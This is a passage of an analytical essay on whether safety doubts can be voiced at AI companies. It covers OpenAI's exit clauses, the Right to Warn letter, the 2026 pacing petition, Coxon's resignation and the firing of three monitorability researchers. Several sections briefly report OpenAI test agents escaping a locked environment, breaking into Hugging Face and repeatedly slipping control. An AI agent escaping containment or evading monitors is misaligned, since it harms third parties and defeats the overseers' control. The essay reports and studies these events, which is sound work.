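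Vox then published the documents. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023. Chief executives often sign documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew about the clauses. But OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how they had got into the documents without his knowledge. His assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity also proves little, since OpenAI had no need to carry out the threat against people who gave in, and according to Vox most former employees did.

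On 23 May OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the ban and removing it from its standard exit papers, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Piper said these included the agreement with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's departing chief scientist, and probably those with leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Some of the emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because a company can change its intentions.

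OpenAI also said that former employees had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. But CNBC, which Mowshowitz quotes, found at least two tender offers in which former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

### The right to warn, and who would decide

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did. The four who were still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and he said he had nothing he wanted to warn about there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell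 endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism through vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
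4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter was a serious mistake. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but argued that the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material on their own judgement, including material that could itself be dangerous. He also feared damage to the trust that had served safety staff well. He wrote that they had talked "nonstop" about the probability of doom with the support of the companies' leaders, and were forbidden only to share confidential information. If they claimed a right to share it, he warned, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

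Achiam was largely right that staff could already discuss catastrophic risk, since the letter itself mentions human extinction. But the evidence against a particular safety claim, such as a failed trial or a shortened test, is nearly always confidential. His red line on confidential information therefore stopped staff from telling outsiders why a particular release might be unsafe.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed his prediction about meetings. She said colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns before launches, even though they knew she might cause a delay, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is encouraging, but she had already earned their trust. By contrast, the evaluator in section one had seen a colleague stop appearing in reviews after delaying a release.

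William Saunders, one of the signatories, answered the charge of carte blanche in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential matters, such as an internal discussion about safety. The third principle would let staff disclose only the other confidential matters. The fourth covered trade secrets too, but he meant it as a fallback. In his example of acceptable conduct, an employee reports a concern anonymously, gets no reply within the company's 30-day limit, and then tells a reporter only as much as she needs to. In one of his examples of misconduct, she ignores a working process and posts trade secrets on Twitter.

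Jacob Hilton, another signatory, explained why the fallback seemed necessary. OpenAI had published a thorough framework for testing dangerous capabilities, but if managers gave a team too little time to carry out the tests, the team could complain only to OpenAI.

Saunders's examples answer much of Achiam's objection, but they leave open who decides that a process has failed. The letter also reserved the freedom to go public while no adequate process existed, and its signatories evidently thought none did. Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to them, supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. A narrower fourth principle could let staff disclose that a company had missed its own safety commitment, without saying how its systems work. A competitor would learn very little from hearing that a monitor had failed two of six day-long trials.

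The letter revealed few such details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The article suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges looked so thin. In July, The Washington Post reported a more specific concern, quoting employees who said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests of another model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date. OpenAI had launched that model in May, four days before Piper's first article.

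### A complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers also challenged the exit papers in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects people who report violations of securities law. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their lawyers, lists four alleged violations: OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, kept the agreements secret, and made staff give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect all the contracts, fine OpenAI and make it tell staff about their rights.

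OpenAI answered that it had already changed its exit process, according to heise's *OpenAI: Whistleblowers seek contract audit by stock authority*. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Senator Grassley asked Altman for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how many had received it. A low number of requests would have been hard to interpret, since employees who need their employer's permission to report it may not ask.

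### Aschenbrenner's memo

While still working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling AI far more capable than people, wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". In his account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a few colleagues and leaders mostly found the memo helpful. After a major security incident, he sent it to two or so board members, and the human resources department officially warned him for doing so.

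OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a planning document that he had cleared of sensitive information and sent to three outside researchers for comment, which was normal at the time. Before he was fired, he said, a lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

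OpenAI said that it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). It also disagreed with many of his claims about its security and his departure. The public has only each side's word on whether the memo played a part in his departure. If he described the warning accurately, it would have been enough to deter others, because the board was the only body in the company that could overrule the chief executive.

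Aschenbrenner said he was about to receive equity worth close to $1 million and refused to sign the exit papers that would have secured it. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, reported that he was running a hedge fund with more than $1.5 billion, a recovery few dismissed researchers can expect. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's readiness to annoy his superiors had been alarming to watch.

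### Exit terms since then

The controversy soon reached Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had never tied a non-disparagement clause to vested equity, but had routinely put such clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June 2024. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. A commenter replied that the agreements he had seen were clear, and that they forbade signers to mention that the agreements existed. McCandlish then explained that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone who had signed one could now say so.

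Anthropic had therefore also used the secrecy clause, at least in some cases, but without OpenAI's threat. A person who refuses severance gives up extra money, as Sophie Zhang did when she turned down roughly $64,000 at Facebook, but keeps everything she has earned. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, credited Anthropic with publicly renouncing the clauses in July 2024.

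The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that Meta weakened it by actively enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

Former OpenAI employees can now criticize the company while holding its shares. Andrew Ho did so in July 2026, the day after he left, when he wrote that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell what they could. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. The waiting period applies whatever he says about OpenAI, but it gives him a financial reason to hope his criticism has little effect. He thought the valuation could fall by half, which would cost him $350,000. A researcher with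 similar shares who knew of a failed safety test would face the same conflict, even without a contract clause forbidding criticism.

Exit contracts are private, and OpenAI's became public because former employees leaked them. It is therefore hard to tell whether Google DeepMind or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treats departing employees any better. Recruits are in a stronger position to ask, because the company doesn't yet control any of their savings. Before an engineer named Kim joined xAI in April 2024, he asked to speak to a founder and to the company's safety adviser about how it handled risk, according to the complaint in a lawsuit he later brought (Sanford Heisler, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026). A recruit could ask to see the exit contract in the same conversation.

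## Open warnings of extinction by AI company staff in 2026

When 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, the four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a warning about the pace of AI development, and 867 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, gave their names. In September, researchers who still worked at Anthropic wrote publicly that AI might kill everyone. The 2026 warnings count against the idea that catastrophic risk is undiscussable at AI developers.

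### A petition that the employers supported

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not mention extinction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

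The counts below come from akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the launch-day list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Andrew Trask estimated the shares of staff from a slightly later count and LinkedIn staff numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes those estimates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
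| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |

By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI were not on the launch-day list. Altman was hardly opposed, since he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

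OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic noted that its own research had pointed to the need for such tools.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement was much too soft. According to its first sentence, AI could make the future dramatically better, but this is "not guaranteed". Soares said nobody would accept such a sentence from engineers who disagreed about whether their bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

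Other critics suspected that the signers wanted to advertise their products or burden their competitors with regulation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, replied that the signers he knew were sincere. The comments signers left on the petition's website support him, because many were too blunt to make good advertising. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

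### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, including the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He added that executives try to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reported that the first post received 169 million views within five days.

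Coxon described something close to a defensive routine, but his colleagues did not behave as the theory predicts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what its makers intend. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

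Anthropic first told CBS that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, according to paddo. A few days later, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. He also said that the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long and that "we need to slow down", as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported. He thought even another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

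Paddo argued that Amodei had agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his solution. Coxon had written that the answer might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote in his essay on the subject that pacing did not mean halting training. These positions do differ, but paddo's verdict that Amodei's agreement "changed nothing" came one day after the essay.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He did not dispute any particular safety claim. His account partly counts in Anthropic's favour, since he had just accused the company of gambling with everyone's lives and had little reason to protect it. But he may not have learned during his four months in pretraining how the company decides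 that a model is safe to release, and he may still have owed it confidentiality.

### Congress and the charge of alarmism

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's posts. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. The Republican leaders who controlled the House showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

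On 5 October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, accused Amodei in a letter of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary". Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Moreno asked how it could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that it said might lead to their extinction. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead. The letter suggests that even general warnings can hurt a company, and that they may hurt it more once it has shareholders to reassure.

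### The case against the thesis

Extinction was discussable at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, because people raised it where it could change a decision. They warned the US government, which can restrict models, and the signers included executives who run the companies. Hubinger said publicly that his employer lacked a plan, and his chief executive then largely agreed with the man Hubinger was defending. Top NASA officials did not know before the Challenger launch that engineers objected to it, whereas nobody at the top of an AI company could say in September 2026 that they had not heard of the danger.

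Open talk might also make narrower doubts easier to raise. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the petition partly because it would create common knowledge, where everyone knows about a concern and knows that everyone else does too. Paddo borrowed Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade" for the replies to Coxon, in which people admitted a private belief once they saw colleagues admit it. An evaluator with a worrying test result could find allies more easily among colleagues who had voiced such concerns openly, and she would not have to persuade them that AI can be dangerous.

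### How talk of extinction can crowd out a smaller doubt

Staff at a firm can discuss the general hazard freely while keeping quiet about a particular safety claim, or about the penalty for doubting one. The petition's signers blame competition between companies and countries, so they accuse no one in particular of a mistake. They also ask the government to act, so a manager can sign the petition and release a model soon after without contradicting himself.

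The comments on the petition fit this reply fairly well. At least 60 of the 70 that akrolsmir copied do not question whether any particular model was safe to release. Most are about the race, the need for international coordination or the speed of progress. Swante Scholz of Google was unusual in worrying that "my company" was contributing to the race. A week before the petition appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, named that incident in his comment, while Vie McCoy of OpenAI, in a post supporting the petition, mentioned only "recent events". This is weak evidence, because people are unlikely to use a petition about the pace of AI to dispute a test result, and OpenAI had already made the incident public.

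Talk of extinction could also replace the narrower doubt. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first. If the evaluator from section one told her release manager that the monitor missed attempts in two of six day-long trials, he could sincerely answer that AI may kill everyone and that a careful company therefore must not fall behind a careless one. She would then have to argue that two failed trials outweigh the risk of extinction, and she may find that harder the more seriously they both take that risk.

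Hubinger's reply to Coxon is the best evidence against this account, because he criticized Anthropic while working there. But the company was not about to release a superintelligence, so his admission did not delay any release his colleagues were working on.

### What would tell the two apart

This defence of the thesis has the same weakness as much of Argyris's work. If silence is taken as evidence that a subject is undiscussable, and speech as evidence that people are avoiding a more awkward subject, then no behaviour could count against the theory. The defence therefore needs evidence that would differ between companies where staff can dispute safety claims and those where they cannot.

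A calculation with invented numbers shows why staff signatures are poor evidence of a company's openness to such disputes and why release records would be better. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is open. If 10 percent of staff in an open company and 9 percent in a closed one would sign a petition that their employer endorses, learning that a randomly chosen employee signed raises that chance only to 53 percent. Now suppose that staff objections delay 30 percent of releases in an open company and 2 percent in a closed one. Starting again from 50 percent, a single such delay raises the chance to about 94 percent, while ten independent releases without one lower it to about 3 percent.

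The delays that Nolan reported in the summer of 2026 had causes other than staff objections. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after government officials examined what it could do. OpenAI also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Altman, but that accident forced the decision. Staff objections could still delay releases without outsiders noticing, because a company that listens well may fix the problem before it announces a date.

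Internal records would settle more because they could show who objected to a release, what the objection was, whether it reached the person who decided, and what happened to the objector's pay and assignments. Past accidents offer another test. OpenAI ran its evaluation on the assumption that the test environment would hold, a safety claim that turned out to be false. An investigator could ask whether anyone had doubts beforehand and how senior the managers who heard those doubts were, as the Rogers Commission did with the O-rings.

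One objection to a product became public in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. The order of events does not show that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting, but colleagues who knew little else could easily have concluded that it did.

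### Speaking on the way out

Tech Brew also described a week of resignations that February:

- **Mrinank Sharma**, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of "interconnected crises" in the world and of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He planned to study poetry.
- **Zoë Hitzig**, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the need for revenue would lead the company to override its own rules.
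- **Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba**, two co-founders of xAI, left with friendly messages and no stated complaint about safety. Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

Hitzig's complaint was the most specific, and it concerned a product that the public could already read about. People who leave can criticize their former employer without worrying about performance reviews or their colleagues' disapproval. Some have presumably tried to change things from inside and given up, so they leave out of a sense of futility as much as fear. Leaving also makes a warning more believable. Coxon told Mills that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI. An employee who gives the same warning while waiting for a stock market listing invites suspicion of a "marketing stunt", a charge that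 Coxon expected and denied.

Someone who has left an AI company can no longer attend its release reviews, and soon knows less about the tests than the people who stayed. Confidentiality also makes specific warnings harder to give than general ones. Public resignations may therefore give outsiders a distorted picture of what staff worry about, because doubts that depend on a test result are the hardest to make public.

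Coxon had spoken about the danger before he left, by signing the July petition. In September he added that Anthropic, which he named, was behaving irresponsibly. Signing the petition had posed little risk to careers at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, or at OpenAI, which had helped to write it. Those two companies had the highest share of staff who signed, although Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI. Even so, 267 of the launch-day signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. They may have feared strangers online more than their managers, but an employer's endorsement evidently did not make everyone feel safe. Signing also did not protect employees in a later dispute about something more specific. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October, although all three had signed by name in July.

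## OpenAI in 2026: the dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, about two months after they signed the petition on pacing AI. The petition is unlikely to be why they were dismissed. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter the three published a week after their dismissal, OpenAI endorsed the petition, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, and Wang had coined the word "pacing". OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, and much of the dispute is about what they told people outside the company.

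In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Beth Barnes founded, to investigate. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its findings in late August. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators wider access, and less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed Korbak.

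The three also shared an interest in keeping AI models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is about to misbehave. In July 2025 they co-wrote a paper that called this method useful but imperfect and possibly fragile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the company's Astra models were harder to monitor. Wang helped lead its program of safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their jobs involved them much more directly in particular safety claims than signing a petition did.

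### What each of them was accused of

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him which message was the problem or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. That only partly answers the complaint, because a contact person can do his job and still share something he should have withheld. But he could hardly answer more fully without knowing which message OpenAI meant.

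Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to outsiders. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for sharing a document, also said he had removed sensitive details from it first. Outsiders cannot tell whether either employee removed enough.

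Wang, whose case did not involve evaluators, said OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

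In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures". The statement also referred to policies on "accessing and handling" such information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026), and "accessing" fits what Wang described. On 9 October the company wrote that they had broken "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but it did not say what any of them had done.

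OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the problem. But when OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. If Korbak's account of his meeting is accurate, the company gave him a reason it did not repeat to the press.

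### A letter about norms

The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that until the previous week, the company had allowed and encouraged staff to raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on outside experts. They also wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

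The three defended themselves mostly by appealing to norms, while OpenAI accused them of breaking policies. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies "as they then stood". Both sides could be telling the truth. A company can have a written rule against sharing internal details, which Argyris would call its espoused theory, and a habit of sharing them whenever an investigation needs it, which he would call its theory-in-use. An employee who follows the habit breaks the rule, but nobody objects until someone decides to enforce it.

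The researchers' description of OpenAI's old culture is a little too generous. They called openness a feature of the company "since its inception", although until May 2024 it had made departing staff promise never to criticize it. Wang herself wrote on X that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. They also had a reason to praise the old norms, because their own conduct looks more ordinary if the company had been open. Still, people with a grievance against a former employer rarely exaggerate how freely they could speak there, so the researchers' testimony deserves some weight.

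The letter ended with three recommendations to OpenAI:

1. Keep the promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and do not use the dismissals as an excuse to end or limit the work with METR.
2. Preserve people's ability to monitor the most advanced models, and do not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
3. Support open discussion between the company's safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how staff may work with them.

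OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" endorsed them and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But following the second recommendation literally would require OpenAI to turn down a better model design whenever it made the model's reasoning harder to read. The third recommendation also fits poorly with OpenAI's defence, because if its policies were already clear, it had little need to set them out. A company may restate a clear rule after a public row, so this is only a small point against OpenAI's account.

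### Retaliation, enforcement or unclear rules

OpenAI may have punished the three researchers for their views, or it may have enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. Its rules may also have been too unclear for anyone in their jobs to follow. OpenAI's internal records would probably differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Records that would help decide |
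|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | OpenAI spared colleagues who had shared just as much but had not campaigned for monitoring or outside scrutiny | Penalties for everyone who broke the same rules, and managers' messages about the three |
| Ordinary enforcement | The written rules are older than the conduct, and OpenAI can identify the information that someone mishandled | The dated rules, access logs and surviving messages |
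| Unclear rules | Colleagues did the same with their managers' knowledge, and written guidance came late or conflicted | Drafts of the investigation's rules, and the answers staff got when they asked what they could share |

The case for retaliation rests partly on the three researchers' views. They had campaigned inside the company to keep its AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal's reporting. It also seems odd that OpenAI dismissed them on the same day for what sound like unrelated offences. Opening an executive's email has little in common with talking to METR, so their shared views appear to be what connects the dismissals.

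A leak investigation could also connect them. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra's design and the difficulty of monitoring it. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Investigators would first suspect people who knew a great deal about monitoring and cared about it. These were also the people most likely to have campaigned for monitorability, so they could have come under investigation even if no manager resented their campaign. The three researchers deny being the source and wrote that the article had undermined their work on limits that several companies would share.

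Parts of their account are also evidence against retaliation. Balesni said senior people at OpenAI supported his work, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called the monitoring method fragile and said it was getting worse. The general problem was therefore plainly discussable. OpenAI could still have punished them for something narrower, such as raising a doubt about one model or making a remark to METR that embarrassed a manager, but no public evidence shows that it did.

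The best evidence that the dismissals were ordinary enforcement came out three weeks later. On 22 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing him details of its model designs. It considered Signal an unapproved app but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny breaking any rules.

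Many people set their messages to disappear simply because they like privacy, but an employee who does this when discussing work also destroys the record that could clear her. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether anyone revealed a design. The report also does not give the number of other OpenAI employees who use Signal for work. If hundreds do and the company dismissed only these three, the chats would look more like a pretext for the dismissals.

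Unclear rules explain Korbak's case quite well. His job was to be open with METR during an investigation that OpenAI itself had requested, while the company was still writing the rules for it. His position resembles that of the subordinates in Argyris's example, whose chief executive told them to take risks and keep out of trouble. But everyone at OpenAI already knew from Aschenbrenner's dismissal that sharing a document with outside researchers could get an employee fired, even if the employee thought it was harmless. Unclear rules also do little to explain Wang's case, because everyone understands that a colleague's email is private. Her defence is that she opened it by accident.

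The three dismissals may have different explanations, and two explanations could both be true of the same person. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic can wait until the critic breaks a real rule, so proof of a violation would not rule out retaliation. Only a comparison with how colleagues who broke the same rule were treated could rule it out. Unclear rules shorten the wait, because nearly everyone will have broken one.

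The public evidence slightly favours unclear rules as the explanation in Korbak's case, but there is too little of it to rank the explanations with any confidence for Balesni or Wang.

### How good is the case for confidentiality?

OpenAI had strong reasons to be strict in the autumn of 2026. A few weeks before the dismissals became public, authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. That case has no known connection with the three researchers, but a company that has just found a suspected spy will naturally look harder at private chats with outsiders. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors. Design details that make the model's reasoning less readable could also help another developer build a model that nobody can monitor, an outcome the three researchers wanted to prevent.

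Good motives do not exempt safety staff from such rules. Joshua Achiam's 2024 objection to letting safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement applies here too. An evaluator will also lose its access if a company cannot trust the evaluator's contacts to pass on only what the company has agreed to share.

This argument justifies having rules and enforcing them, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the rules vague or for not telling Korbak in writing what he did. OpenAI could have told him privately which message broke which rule without revealing anything to a competitor.

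Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who have worked inside a leading AI developer and help AI whistleblowers, criticized the dismissals in a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. They pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days earlier. They argued that the company had promised to be open with evaluators and then, if the reports were right, dismissed people for being open with them.

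The contrast is less damning than it sounds, because a company can promise an evaluator access under a contract and still forbid its staff to send that evaluator whatever they like. The description also fits Wang poorly, since she said OpenAI dismissed her over an email inbox. Turner, Scorah and Koch make a stronger case that outsiders should not simply take OpenAI's word. They wrote that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman replied that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. The slow disclosure is a good reason to want someone else to check OpenAI's account of the dismissals, though it does not show that OpenAI lied about the three employees.

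A court may eventually see some of the relevant records. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had missed warnings, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The dismissals are a separate matter, as is whether a whistleblower statute would cover the three researchers. But the state's lawyers have an obvious interest in what OpenAI told METR and when, and those messages could also show which rules applied to Korbak at the time.

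### Why colleagues may go quiet whichever explanation is right

Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Her colleagues would be right to conclude this if the company did retaliate, but they might conclude it even if the company fairly enforced a reasonable rule. They know that Korbak talked to METR and that a guard walked him out, but not what he did wrong, if anything, so they cannot tell whether they have done the same. Their safest response is to avoid everything he was known for, including work that OpenAI wanted him to do.

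Unclear rules can silence people even when nobody wants to silence them. Suppose an employee is helping an outside evaluator and can tell her any share x of what he knows, from none (0) to all (1). Telling her everything is worth b to him, and telling her a share x is worth bx. If he tells her more than the company allows, he loses his job, which is worth c to him. If c is more than half of b and he knows that the limit is one half, he tells her half and keeps his job.

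Now suppose the line could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. The chance that he has crossed it is then x, and his expected gain is

bx − cx = (b − c)x.

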